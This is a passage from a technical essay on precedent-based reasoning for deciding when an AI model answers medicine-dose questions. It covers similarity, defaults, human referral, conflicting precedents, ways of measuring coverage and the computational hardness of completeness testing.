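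Similarity did slightly better than a fortiori reasoning even where a single outcome was forced. The totals imply that similarity matched the experts in about 95 per cent of those cases, while the forced outcome matched them in about 94 per cent. Nouwens and colleagues attribute many of the errors to conflicting precedents. Only 54.5 per cent of the 15,843 past cases without free text were consistent with the rest.

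This is good evidence that similarity can reproduce experts' decisions, but the experts may sometimes have been wrong. The office also had many thousands of precedents, so a new applicant was likely to resemble an earlier one closely. The dose assistant has only two precedents, and the question with A1 and W1 agrees with each of them on three of the six factors. Nouwens and colleagues choose arbitrarily between equally similar precedents, so the decision here would be arbitrary. If the designers had left A2 off the list, Precedent 1 would be more similar and the assistant would answer. Whether it helps someone who may be at risk would therefore depend on whether the designers thought to list the leaflet.

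This kind of similarity also doesn't depend on which side a fact favours. Suppose that, in addition to A1 and W1, a carer needs the figure tonight. This is a reason to answer, but it makes the question more like Precedent 2, which also involved a carer. The two precedents were tied before, but the question now agrees with Precedent 2 on four factors and with Precedent 1 on two, so the assistant declines.

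### Using a fixed default

A designer could tell the assistant to decline unless a precedent forces it to answer. Under the reason model, the assistant would then answer in 8 situations and decline in the other 56. The results of this rule are easy to predict and never contradict either precedent. The rule makes sense if a harmful answer is much worse than an unnecessary refusal, or if most undecided questions should be declined anyway.

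Neither condition holds in the driving data, and either default would get many cases wrong. Of the 4,704 cases without a single forced outcome, the experts had found 2,570 applicants fit and 2,134 unfit. A cautious default would have turned away all the fit applicants, and the opposite default would have passed all the unfit ones. Because the cases are so evenly divided, choosing a default mostly means choosing which kind of mistake to make.

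Default decisions should also stay out of the case base. Suppose the assistant declines a question with A1, A2, A3 and W1 only because declining is the default, and somebody records this as a precedent with W1 as the reason. The reason model then forces declining in all 32 situations with W1, though nobody has weighed self-harm against anything. (A trained model also does something in undecided cases, but it need not follow a default that anyone chose.)

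### Referring the case to a person

A system can also apply the precedents where they settle a case and leave the other cases to a person. This assumes that a suitable person is available in time and will decide better than a default or a similarity measure would.

In 2020, Odekerken and Bex, in *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop*, described a system of this kind for the Dutch police, who receive thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year. Some of the web shops involved are fraudulent, while others merely used an unreliable delivery service. The system works in these steps:

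1. A program collects the shop's web pages and extracts features from them, such as a quality mark.
2. It applies rules to find the relevant factors. If the shop displays a quality mark but the company behind the mark has no record of it, for example, the mark is probably fake.
3. It compares these factors with earlier cases under the result model and labels the shop trustworthy, fraudulent or undecided.
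4. If the shop is undecided, an analyst chooses a label and adds the case to the case base.

In the last step, the undecided case is referred to an analyst, who is free to choose either label, and the choice becomes a precedent that binds later decisions. If the facts are complete, the new precedent can't create a contradiction, because no earlier one forced the opposite label. It may also settle other shops that would otherwise have needed an analyst.

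Some cases need more facts before anyone judges them. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, give the example of a shop with six complaints and no registered trustmark. The program has found no page of terms and conditions but may have missed one, and nobody has tested the shop's payment option. If an analyst tests the option and finds that it is fake, an earlier case forces the label "fraudulent", whether or not the terms exist. If it is not fake, the shop stays undecided. The system can therefore flag the payment option as worth testing.

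Missing facts can also take away the analyst's free choice. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases*, treat a decision on incomplete facts as covering every way the gaps might be filled. Suppose analysts have trusted a shop with few complaints and a working safe-payment option, and distrusted another with many complaints, some retracted, and no such option on display. A new shop displays the option, but nobody knows whether it works or how many complaints there are. The label "trustworthy" would then cover a worse shop than the distrusted one, with the same complaints and a fake payment option. The label "untrustworthy" would cover a shop identical to the trusted one. Either label would make the case base inconsistent, so the analyst has to find out more before recording a decision. If the option turns out to work, the analyst can record the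 shop as trustworthy without knowing the exact level of complaints.

Odekerken and Bex wrote while the system was still under construction, and they give no count of shops settled or referred. Odekerken and colleagues report that a national police force had a simplified version by 2023. A count of referrals would only partly show how much work the precedents save, because analysts in the 2020 design also check the advice in settled cases. They check every piece of advice because the police take fraudulent shops offline.

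The number of people available limits any such policy. Ekhart (2022) writes in *Taking down malicious webshops* that the Dutch reporting centre for internet fraud could not keep up with the reports it received. According to NL Times' *New warnings issued over fraudulent webshops ahead of holiday season*, the centre later expected more than 40,000 reports of purchase and sales fraud in one year, roughly 14,000 of them about online stores that never delivered. Referral may also be too slow. If a carer needs a figure tonight and the reviewer replies tomorrow, the assistant has in effect declined.

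A person who sees a lot of good advice may also stop checking it properly. Odekerken and Bex try to prevent this by telling the analyst what would change the advice, so the analyst has something specific to check. In their example, a shop with valid company and tax numbers seems trustworthy, but would no longer seem so if its payments went to a foreign bank account.

Sometimes the analyst disagrees with a forced label. Odekerken and colleagues suggest four ways to keep the case base consistent:

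- leave the new decision out of the case base;
- remove the earlier cases that force the other label;
- correct the recorded facts of those earlier cases;
- correct the recorded facts of the new case.

The 2020 design also lets the analyst add a missing factor. This is useful when fraudsters invent a new trick, but it can also let the analyst avoid being bound by earlier decisions, a problem that troubled critics of a fortiori constraint.

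### When the precedents already conflict

If a case base forces both outcomes in a situation, neither is permitted under the definition used so far, because the opposite of each is forced. But the assistant still has to do something. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* develops a suggestion of Horty's that solves this problem for the reason model. A new decision is permitted if it adds no conflicts to the ranking of reasons beyond those already there.

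Canavotto defines an outcome as required exactly when some precedent forces it and none forces the opposite. If precedents force both outcomes, the decision-maker may choose either. She proves that under this definition at least one outcome is always permitted.

Suppose two designers disagree about the question with A1 and W1. One declines it because of W1, the other answers it because of A1, and both decisions enter the case base. If the same question comes up again, the assistant may answer or decline, but two variations of the question are still settled. If the medicine is also dangerous in a small overdose (W2), the assistant must decline, because the earlier refusal still applies and the designer who answered never considered that risk together with self-harm. If the figure is in the public leaflet (A2) and W2 is absent, the assistant must answer, because the earlier answer still applies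 and the designer who declined never considered a case where the figure was also public.

Canavotto argues that one permitted decision may still be better than another. She suggests preferring a decision that contradicts fewer precedents than its rival and is supported by at least as many. Suppose another designer had also answered a question with A1, A2 and W1 because the user was a clinician. Two precedents would then support answering the original question again and contradict declining, while one would do the reverse, so her criterion favours answering. But the criterion gives every precedent equal weight, so the preference may only reflect which questions happened to reach the designers more often.

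## Measuring how much is left undecided

Whatever designers do with undecided situations, they need to know how common these are. Referring them to a person is practical if they make up one question in a hundred, but probably not if they make up half. The result depends on whether designers count the situations that could arise, the questions people actually ask, or the complete policies that still fit the precedents. A case base can leave little undecided by one of these measures and a lot by another.

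### Counting possible situations

*Uniform coverage* is the share of all possible situations that the precedents settle, with every situation given equal weight. The two dose precedents settle 8 of the 64 situations under the result model, so their uniform coverage is 12.5 per cent. For a single precedent, the designers can calculate this share from the number of conditions that a new situation has to meet. For several precedents, they also have to subtract the overlaps.

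Suppose they add two cases, X and Y, in which the assistant answered.

| Answered precedent | Factors present | Answering is forced when | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1 | A1, A2, W2 | A1 and A2 hold, W1 and W3 don't | 4 |
| Case X | A1, A3, W2, W3 | A1 and A3 hold, W1 doesn't | 8 |
| Case Y | A2, A3, W1, W2 | A2 and A3 hold, W3 doesn't | 8 |

Two precedents overlap in the situations that meet both sets of conditions. Here each pair overlaps in the same two situations, where A1, A2 and A3 hold, W1 and W3 don't, and W2 may go either way. Adding 4, 8 and 8 gives 20, but this counts each of those two situations three times. Subtracting the four extra counts leaves 16. With the four situations in which Precedent 2 forces declining, the case base settles 20 of 64, or about 31 per cent.

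This method soon becomes impractical, because 30 precedents can overlap in more than a billion combinations. A computer could instead check every situation separately. That is easy with 26 factors, which allow 67 million situations, but not with 60, which allow a billion billion.

There is probably no fast general method for an exact count. Each precedent forces its outcome when all the conditions on its list hold, and the case base forces that outcome when at least one precedent does. A formula of this shape is called a *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF. *Model Counting meets F0 Estimation* (2021) credits Leslie Valiant with showing that counting the solutions of a logical formula is *#P-complete*. Such problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, for which nobody knows a fast method. His 1979 work covered even very simple formulas of the kind that case bases produce.

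### Estimating the count

An approximate count is much easier. Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a method in the 1980s, which *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains. To estimate how many situations have answering forced, a program lists the answered precedents in any order and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a precedent at random, with a probability proportional to the number of situations it settles.
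2. Pick one of those situations at random.
3. Record a success if no earlier precedent on the list also settles that situation.

Each settled situation can produce a success through only one precedent, the earliest one that settles it. Multiplying the success rate by the sum of the separate counts therefore estimates the true total. In the example, the separate counts add up to 20, and 16 of these combinations of precedent and situation are successes. A long run would have a success rate of about 80 per cent, giving an estimate of about 16.

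The success rate is always at least one divided by the number of precedents, so the number of draws needed depends on the size of the case base, not on the number of possible situations. *Engineering an Efficient Approximate DNF-Counter* (2024) sets out the formal version, in which the user chooses an error margin and a confidence level. The running time grows only moderately as these become stricter.

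The method's error is relative, such as 1 per cent of the true count. *On Hashing-Based Approaches to Approximate DNF-Counting* (2017) warns that a good relative estimate of one set need not give a good relative estimate of everything outside it. Suppose a case base settles 99.9 per cent of situations, leaving 0.1 per cent undecided. An estimate that is 1 per cent too low puts coverage at 98.9 per cent and the undecided share at 1.1 per cent, which is eleven times the true figure.

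No better method is likely to remove this problem in general. If all the precedents have the same outcome, the undecided situations are the solutions of a formula with the opposite shape, in which at least one condition from each of several lists must hold. *FPTAS for Counting Monotone CNF* (2013) explains that even approximately counting the solutions of such formulas is NP-hard in general.

These difficulties matter less if a developer only needs to know coverage to within a few percentage points. She can draw 1,000 situations at random, check each against the precedents, and report the share with a forced outcome. With 95 per cent confidence, that share will be within about 3 points of the true figure, however many factors there are. Simple random sampling fails only when the share being measured is tiny. A precedent with 40 conditions settles about one situation in a trillion, so a random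 sample would almost certainly include none of the situations it settles.

### What equal weight hides

Some of the situations in the count can't occur. In Bench-Capon's example from trade secrets law, one factor is that the owner disclosed the information to outsiders, and another is that the owner restricted what those outsiders could pass on. The second factor can't be present without the first, so only three of the four combinations are possible. If a list of factors contained ten separate pairs like this, only about 6 per cent of the descriptions would be possible, and uniform coverage would mostly measure how well the precedents settle impossible cases.

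If graded facts such as age and number of prior offences have no upper limit, they can combine in infinitely many ways. The share of situations settled is then undefined unless someone caps the values or gives them weights.

Even when every situation is possible, some are much more common than others. Uniform coverage gives a clinician's routine question the same weight as one that combines all six dose factors, which the assistant might never receive.

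### Counting the questions people ask

*Traffic coverage* is the share of actual questions for which the case base forces an outcome. To estimate it, the designers take a random sample of incoming questions, record the factors in each and apply the precedents. If 250 of 1,000 sampled questions have a forced outcome, the estimate is 25 per cent, and the 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000) ≈ 0.027,

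or about 2.7 percentage points either way. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

The same two dose precedents can have very different traffic coverage in different places. Suppose a hospital and a public health app use the assistant, and that the factors occur independently of one another with these invented frequencies:

| | Hospital | Public app |
|---|---|---|
| The user is a verified clinician (A1) | 80% | 2% |
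| The figure is in the public leaflet (A2) | 90% | 90% |
| There are signs of self-harm (W1) | 2% | 2% |
| A small overdose is dangerous (W2) | 50% | 50% |
| The user wants to get round a prescriber's limit (W3) | 5% | 5% |
| **Traffic coverage** | **67%** | **1.8%** |

Uniform coverage is 12.5 per cent for both the hospital and the public app. In the hospital, most questions come from clinicians who ask about figures in the leaflet, and Precedent 1 settles nearly all of those. The public app has few such users, so its designers still have to decide how to handle most of the questions it receives.

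The hospital's precedents settle 67 per cent of all questions but only 1 per cent of those that show signs of self-harm, because Precedent 1 never applies to these questions and Precedent 2 seldom does. A sample of 1,000 questions would contain only about 20 of them, so the designers could easily miss the problem. They should draw a separate sample of the questions where a mistake would do the most harm, and report its coverage on its own.

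Traffic coverage also depends on how accurately the factors are recorded. If a program misses signs of self-harm, a clinician's question may look identical to Precedent 1, and the designers will count it as settled when it is undecided. The figure also goes out of date when the users change. A hospital that opened its assistant to patients could not rely on a sample from the months when only staff used it.

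Traffic coverage for the Dutch decisions on fitness to drive was about 38 per cent, counting only test cases with a single forced outcome. The sampling margin is about one percentage point.

### Counting the policies that remain

A third measure counts the complete classifications, or policies, that agree with the precedents and respect the strength order. This shows how much freedom the designers still have in filling the gaps. The number of undecided situations doesn't show this by itself, because deciding one situation often limits their choices in others.

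Take a smaller version of the dose example with only three factors, A1, W1 and W2. There are 8 situations and 20 classifications that respect the order. Suppose the assistant answers a clinician despite signs of self-harm and a dangerous medicine, so that all three factors are present. Answering is then forced in the four situations with A1. The other four remain undecided, and if the designers could choose each outcome independently, there would be 16 ways to fill them in. Only six of these respect the order. For users who are not clinicians, the assistant can

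- never answer;
- answer only if W1 and W2 are both absent;
- answer whenever W1 is absent;
- answer whenever W2 is absent;
- answer unless W1 and W2 are both present;
- always answer.

The usual unit for such a reduction is the *bit*, which corresponds to halving the number of possibilities. The number of bits left undecided is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifications still possible, so it falls from log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58.

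A different case base can settle the same number of situations but leave more classifications possible. Suppose the assistant answered when only A1 and W2 were present, and declined when only W1 was present. These two decisions also settle four of the eight situations. The other four form two pairs, and the members of each pair differ only in whether the medicine is dangerous. In each pair, the assistant can answer in both situations, decline in both, or answer only when the medicine is safe. That leaves 3 × 3 = 9 classifications.

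| Case base | Situations settled | Classifications left | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precedents | 0 of 8 | 20 | 4.32 |
| Answered with A1, W1 and W2 | 4 of 8 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Answered with A1 and W2; declined with W1 | 4 of 8 | 9 | 3.17 |

The number of bits also gives a lower limit on how many more decisions are needed in the worst case. Each new decision has two possible outcomes, and at least one of them leaves half or more of the classifications possible. So if the designers might want any of the 20 classifications, no method of choosing cases is guaranteed to identify the right one in fewer than five decisions. With luck they may need fewer, as when two decisions settled all 64 dose situations.

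This limit grows very quickly with the number of factors. The six dose factors allow 7,828,354 classifications, or about 22.9 bits. Most of this freedom concerns situations where the facts are evenly balanced. Suppose the assistant answers when at least four of the six facts favour answering, counting the absence of a W factor as favouring it, and declines when at most two do. In the other 20 situations, exactly three facts favour answering, and the designers can decide each of these independently without violating the order. These decisions account for 20 of the 22.9 bits. With 26 factors, the same argument gives at least 10.4 million bits.

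Such numbers can make a case base look less useful than it is. The measure treats every order-respecting classification as equally likely, including a huge number that no sensible person would adopt. A designer who thinks mostly in a few simple rules can identify her policy with far fewer decisions than the measure suggests. The exact count is also hard to compute for more than a few factors. Without an agreed list of factors, a developer can't compute it at all, although disagreement between several trained models may be a rough substitute.

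The count of remaining classifications also does not depend on how often a question occurs. In the hospital, settling one common situation could help thousands of users but reduce the number of bits only slightly.

### Searching for a gap

If all 1,000 situations in a random sample have a forced outcome, the undecided share is probably below about 0.3 per cent, but it may not be zero. To prove that a case base is complete, a program has to show that no undecided situation exists.

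Van Woerkom and three colleagues did this in 2024 with Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Given the precedents, Z3 searches for a situation in which neither outcome is forced. In the dose example, that situation would have to fail at least one of Precedent 1's four conditions and at least one of Precedent 2's. Z3 might return the question with A1 and W1. If it instead proves that no such situation exists, the case base is complete.

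This test doesn't measure how large the gap is. A case base with one undecided situation in a million fails it, just as an empty one does. But the test gives the designers a specific undecided case, which they can decide.

### How hard the search can be

Checking consistency means comparing each answered precedent with each declined one. Completeness is harder to check because a gap may be anywhere among the possible situations. For factors, checking completeness is a well-known problem in computer science.

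To see the connection, restate every fact so that it favours answering. "There are signs of self-harm" becomes "there are no signs of self-harm", and so on. Precedent 2 forces declining only when all of these restated facts are false:

- the user is a clinician;
- the figure is in the leaflet;
- there are no signs of self-harm;
- a small overdose is harmless.

A situation escapes Precedent 2 if at least one fact on this list is true. Every other declined precedent would have its own list, and a situation escapes all the declined precedents if it includes at least one fact from each list. Such a set of facts is called a *hitting set*. It is *minimal* if removing any fact would leave some list with no fact in the set.

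In a consistent case base, the favourable facts of each answered precedent form a hitting set, meaning that they include at least one fact from every declined precedent's list. Otherwise, some declined precedent would force the opposite outcome. If the case base is also complete, answering is forced in every situation where no declined precedent forces declining, so each such situation contains all the favourable facts of some answered precedent. A consistent case base is therefore complete exactly when its answered landmarks are the minimal hitting sets of the declined precedents' lists.

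The dose example is far from this. Precedent 2 gives a single list of four facts, so there are four minimal hitting sets of one fact each. To complete the case base without another refusal, the designers would need to answer four cases, each with only one of these facts in favour of answering and everything else against it, whereas their only answered precedent has four facts in its favour.

The *monotone duality problem* is to decide whether one family of sets contains exactly the minimal hitting sets of another. *Bounds for variables with few occurrences in conjunctive normal forms* (2014) describes the equivalent task of finding an assignment that satisfies two-sided constraints of this kind. The task is easier when the case base is consistent. If the case base could contain contradictions, finding an undecided situation would be NP-complete.

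Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published the best general algorithm in 1996. For a case base of total size N, its running time is at most about

N^(log N / log log N),

apart from a constant in the exponent. An algorithm counts as *polynomial*, and usually as efficient, if the exponent stays fixed as N grows. Here the exponent grows, but very slowly. If we ignore the constant and use base-2 logarithms, it is about 3 when N is a thousand and still below 5 when N is a million.

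Fredman and Khachiyan also gave a simpler, slower algorithm, which shows how such a test can work. It picks a fact and splits the problem into situations where the fact holds and situations where it doesn't. In each part, it removes the precedents that have become redundant, then splits again, until the remaining problems are trivial.

Whether a polynomial algorithm exists remained unknown for decades. *Minimal-to-Maximal Conversion Search Is Not Output-Polynomial* (August 2026) still calls the corresponding question about listing all minimal hitting sets the most important open question in its field. In October, Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026) proved in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* that no polynomial algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This widely used but unproven assumption implies that 3SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether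 certain logical formulas can be satisfied, takes exponential time in the worst case.

In terms of precedents, their proof turns such a formula into a consistent case base that has an undecided situation exactly when the formula has a solution. The case base is large but grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of variables. A polynomial-time completeness test could therefore solve the formula faster than is possible under the hypothesis. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and Kobayashi and colleagues then reconstructed and checked it. The preprint is very recent, so other specialists have had little time to examine it.

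Worst-case results don't show that a typical case base will be difficult. Elbassioni (2026), in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*, proves without assuming the hypothesis that both 1996 algorithms take more than polynomial time on specially constructed inputs. But he notes that several practical implementations run much faster than the theoretical limits suggest.

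The difficulty also depends on how many conditions each precedent imposes. *Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs* (2026) restates the known result that listing minimal hitting sets is feasible when no list has more than a fixed number of members. For example, if every declined precedent imposes at most four or five conditions, a program can list the minimal hitting sets one by one and stop when it reaches one that the answered precedents don't include.

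### Three case bases and their gaps

Van Woerkom's group tested completeness on data for which they knew the correct outcome of every possible case, because a rule had produced the labels. One set used the ages and numbers of prior offences in the COMPAS records. The researchers replaced what each person had gone on to do with the output of a simple rule, which other researchers had found with a program called CORELS. It predicts reoffending for

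- everyone aged 18 to 20;
- anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors;
- anyone with more than three priors.

The resulting 907 cases are fully consistent, whereas only about 4 per cent of cases were consistent when the researchers used the same two facts with the real outcomes. Six landmarks do all the work:

| Age | Priors | Prediction | Forces the same prediction for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | no | anyone 21 or older with at most 1 prior |
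| 24 | 3 | no | anyone 24 or older with at most 3 |
| 20 | 0 | yes | anyone 20 or younger |
| 23 | 2 | yes | anyone 23 or younger with at least 2 |
| 68 | 4 | yes | anyone 68 or younger with at least 4 |
| 75 | 5 | yes | anyone 75 or younger with at least 5 |

The case base is not complete, because it leaves open anyone over 68 with exactly four priors and anyone over 75 with five or more. If neither age nor priors has a limit, there are infinitely many such combinations. But none of the 907 cases falls in this gap, and for 901 of them another case forces the outcome. For a court that sees similar people, traffic coverage would probably be close to 100 per cent.

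To close the gap, the researchers recorded every age above 100 as "100+" and added one case, a person aged 100+ with four priors and the prediction "yes". This case forces a "yes" for everyone with at least four priors, which makes the last two landmarks in the table redundant. The case base is now consistent and complete with only five landmarks. Priors still have no upper limit, but completeness doesn't require one once age is capped.

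A second set of cases concerns an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Bench-Capon devised it in 1993 to test neural networks. In the reduced version, a claimant qualifies if she

- is at least 60;
- has paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
- is the patient's spouse;
- is not absent from the United Kingdom;
- has no more than £3,000 in capital.

Each of these facts always favours the same side, and the set of 96,348 cases is consistent. A test with Z3 showed that the set was still incomplete. Whenever Z3 returned an undecided situation, the researchers used the rule to label it, added it to the case base and ran the test again. They ended with a consistent and complete case base that had 19 landmarks.

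This number follows from the rule. A claimant only just qualifies if she is exactly 60, has £3,000 and has missed one of the five contributions, which can happen in five ways. A claimant only just fails if she misses a single condition by the smallest possible amount and is as strong as possible on everything else. She may be 59, have £3,001, not be the spouse, or be absent from the country, which gives four cases. She may instead have paid exactly three of the five contributions, which can happen in ten ways. The total is 5 + 4 + 10 = 19.

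Nearly 100,000 randomly generated cases therefore left open some outcomes that 19 well-chosen cases can settle. The remaining gaps may have been very small, since a random claimant is rarely exactly on the borderline in one respect and ideal in all the others. The completeness test can't distinguish small gaps from large ones.

The same procedure would never finish on the original CORELS cases, because another case could always involve someone older with more priors. It also depends on a reliable source of labels. In these experiments the rule supplied them immediately, but designers of an assistant would have to make each decision themselves. If a decision contradicted a precedent, the procedure would stop with an inconsistent case base.

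The third set covers the duty to repair damage under Dutch tort law, the law of wrongful acts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 situations, and the case base includes all of them, so it is complete. But only 98.6 per cent of the cases are consistent. In the other 14, the precedents force both outcomes.

A likely explanation is that, under the legal rule, breaking a statutory duty can count for or against a duty to repair the damage. The breach can make an act wrongful, which supports the duty to repair, but it rules that duty out if the statute was not meant to prevent that sort of damage. The researchers again ordered the facts by logistic regression, which gives each fact the same direction in all cases. If the regression treated a breach as a reason against the duty to repair, the rule implies exactly 14 inconsistent cases: seven in which the breach is the only thing that makes the act wrongful,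 and the same seven situations without the breach.

### Complete but wrong

The CORELS and reduced benefit case bases became complete because the precedents described a sensible rule in full. A case base can also become complete because of a contradiction. This happened with another version of the hospital benefit, which recorded only the claimant's age and sex, whether the patient was an in-patient or an out-patient, and the distance to the hospital. Women qualified from age 60 and men from 65. The distance had to be short for an in-patient and long for an out-patient.

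Z3 proved that this case base of 32,876 cases is complete, so its uniform coverage is 100 per cent. However, the precedents force a refusal in every situation and also force payment whenever the claimant is entitled to the benefit, so they force contradictory outcomes for every entitled claimant.

A single refused case causes the universal refusal. If the order ranks women above men, out-patients above in-patients, and short distances above long ones, then a 100-year-old woman visiting an out-patient next door has the strongest possible claim. But her claim is refused, because under the rule a visit to an out-patient qualifies only if the distance is long. Every other claim is at most as strong as hers, so refusing hers forces the refusal of all the others.

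The average consistency of about two thirds combines 86.4 per cent for refused claims with 0 per cent for claims that should have succeeded. These percentages imply that such claims make up between a fifth and a quarter of the cases, and the contradictions affect every one of them. Because the average doesn't show this difference, consistency needs separate figures for each outcome.

| Case base | Cases | Consistent cases | Complete? |
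|---|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule | 907 | 100% | no, until the researchers capped age and added a case |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% | yes |
| Hospital benefit, all facts | 99,988 | 48.5% | no |
| Hospital benefit, four facts | 32,876 | 66% | yes |
| Hospital benefit, reduced version | 96,348 | 100% | no, until Z3 found the missing cases |

Such figures can depend heavily on how the facts are ordered. In the version with all the facts, consistency rose from 48.5 to 71.1 per cent when the researchers ordered them using simple correlations instead of logistic regression. The two methods disagreed only about distance. Because distance has no fixed direction in this rule, both methods gave it a coefficient very close to zero, and the sign was more or less a matter of chance. In his thesis, van Woerkom concludes that the model suits data in which each fact clearly favours one outcome and fits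 other data poorly.

To avoid being misled, designers can split coverage into three shares: situations where the precedents force exactly one outcome, situations where they force both, and situations where they force neither. These shares are 12.5, 0 and 87.5 per cent for the two dose precedents, and 98.6, 1.4 and 0 per cent for the Dutch tort cases. Only the first share measures how often the assistant has a clear instruction. Where the precedents force both outcomes, designers need to correct the precedents or the factors rather than add more examples.

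Collections of precedents in legal practice may contain such conflicts, as Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) point out in *When Precedents Clash*. Their model takes account of which court decided each case and when. It doesn't treat a decision as binding if a later court overruled it, or if the deciding court overlooked a precedent it should have followed. Anyone measuring the coverage of such a collection should remove these decisions first. Removing them can't create new conflicts, but it may lower coverage if a removed decision was the only precedent that settled some situation.

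## Which examples settle the most, and what a wrong one costs

Designers who write their own examples can choose which case to decide next instead of waiting for cases to arrive. A good choice can save them many decisions. But if a case settles many situations, deciding it wrongly does a lot of damage.

### Two cases that settle everything

Under the result model, two decisions can settle all 64 dose situations. In the first, the assistant answers a question when only A1 favors answering and W1, W2 and W3 all weigh against it. In the second, it declines a question when A2 and A3 favor answering and nothing weighs against it. Together, these decisions amount to the rule "answer clinicians and nobody else", so they work only if A1 alone should determine whether the assistant answers.

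If the designers decline the first question, they are forced to decline in only two situations, the question itself and the same question from someone who isn't a clinician. Precedent 2 already covers the second. The first question can therefore settle half of all situations or almost none, depending on how the designers decide it.

Of the 7,828,354 classifications that respect the strength order, only six need exactly two cases to pin them down. In each of these six, a different factor decides every outcome by itself. A rule with two requirements, such as "answer clinicians who show no signs of self-harm", needs three cases. In one, the assistant answers although only those two facts favour answering. In each of the other two, it declines because one requirement fails, although everything else favours answering.

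### Learning a rule that nobody has written down

Designers usually start without a rule and discover what they think by deciding cases. Gerbner, Imolay and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of a Monotone Boolean Function with k "Reasons"*, restate a classic result about how many decisions this can take. With n factors, the worst case is

C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(n, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. Korobkov proved that no method can guarantee fewer, and Hansel found a method that never needs more. For the six dose factors the bound is 20 + 15 = 35. For CATO's 26 factors it is 20,058,300.

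A balanced rule can require 35 decided examples. Suppose the designers want to answer whenever at least three of the six facts favour answering, counting the absence of a W factor as favourable. Exactly three facts are favourable in 20 situations, and exactly two in 15. If the designers changed their decision in any one of these 35 situations, the new policy would still respect the order and agree with the old one everywhere else. The other decisions therefore can't settle that situation, so the designers have to decide all 35 directly.

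Hansel's method sorts the 64 situations into 20 chains. Each step along a chain changes one fact in favour of answering. Five chains contain a single situation, nine contain three, five contain five and one contains seven. The designers start with the shortest chains.

Any three neighbours in a longer chain are a situation F, F with fact p improved, and F with both p and q improved. Hansel builds the chains so that F with only q improved always lies in a shorter chain, which the designers have already decided. If they chose to answer there, answering is forced in the strongest of the three neighbours, and if they chose to decline, declining is forced in the weakest. Three neighbours can therefore never all be undecided, so no chain needs more than two questions. The five single situations need one question each and the other 15 chains at most two, for a total of at most 35.

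The method depends on seeing each answer before choosing the next question. Gerbner and colleagues point out that if the designers had to send a panel all their questions in one batch, the order would not let them leave out any of the 64 situations in the worst case.

The bound is much larger than two partly because the pair of cases only confirms a rule somebody already had in mind, whereas Hansel's method has to find the rule. It is also larger because the balanced rule has 35 separate borderline cases, while a single fact decides every case under "answer clinicians and nobody else".

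Designers need far fewer questions if they know in advance that the rule is simple. Gerbner and colleagues count the "reasons" in a rule, meaning the smallest combinations of favourable facts that are enough for a yes. If the designers know that there is exactly one such combination, one question per factor is enough. They start from a case in which every fact favours answering and make one fact at a time unfavourable. If they would then decline, that fact is part of the combination. With 26 factors, this takes 26 questions, and a rule with two combinations takes 52. For three combinations, the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of factors.

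Wrongly assuming that a rule is simple can be dangerous, though. Suppose the designers want the assistant to answer clinicians, and also anyone who asks for a leaflet figure and shows no signs of self-harm. This rule has two combinations, and turning any single fact against answering leaves at least one of them intact, so the designers would choose to answer in all six tests. If they assumed there was only one combination, they would conclude that no fact is necessary and that the assistant should always answer. That doesn't follow from the strength order, under which the six answers force answering in only seven situations. One more test, with every fact against answering, would reveal the mistake.

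### Choosing the next question

Few designers will decide even 35 cases in a row, so they want the early ones to settle as much as possible. Soons and Feelders (2014), in *Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints in Active Learning for Ordinal Classification*, test a simple procedure that Barile and Feelders had proposed two years earlier:

1. List the undecided situations.
2. For each one, count how many undecided situations an answer would settle, and how many a refusal would settle.
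3. Take the smaller of the two numbers, which is what the question settles at worst.
4. Decide the situation for which this smaller number is largest.
5. Add the decision to the case base, remove everything it settles from the list, and start again.

After the two dose precedents, 56 situations are undecided under the result model. Here are four of them:

| Factors present | Newly settled if answered | Newly settled if declined | Settled at worst |
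|---|---|---|---|
| A1, W1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A1, W1, W2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| A1, W1, W2, W3 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| A2, A3 | 1 | 28 | 1 |

No question is guaranteed to settle more than six situations, and 12 questions tie at that number. One of them is the familiar case of the clinician who shows signs of self-harm while asking about a harmless medicine. Suppose the designers choose this question and decide to decline. The case base now settles 14 situations. They repeat the count and find two questions that would each settle at least six more. In one of them, someone wants a leaflet figure to get round a prescriber's limit (A2, W3). Whatever the designers decide there, they will have settled at least 20 of the 64 situations.

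The procedure ranks cases by their less helpful outcome, so the two that could settle everything come near the bottom. Designers with a hunch about how they would decide can do better on average. The question with A1 against W1, W2 and W3 settles 28 new situations if they answer and one if they decline, so they can expect it to settle more than six if they think the chance that they would answer is above about 19 per cent. Torvik and Triantaphyllou (2002), in *Minimizing the Average Query Complexity of Learning Monotone Boolean Functions*, likewise try to minimize the average number of questions rather than the worst case.

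*Generalized binary search* instead picks the question on which the remaining classifications divide most evenly. In an example from Soons and Feelders with ten cases and 22 possible classifications, it chooses a case that splits the classifications 10 to 12 but may settle only two cases, while the simpler procedure chooses one that splits them 13 to 9 and settles five cases either way. Binary search also has to count the remaining classifications, which is impractical for more than a few factors, though Soons and Feelders found a fast way to count them when there are only two graded facts.

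When there are many factors, even listing the undecided situations takes too long. Designers can instead apply the procedure to a sample of real questions and count only those. This favours cases that settle common questions, but it may miss rare questions that matter more.

### What the experiments found

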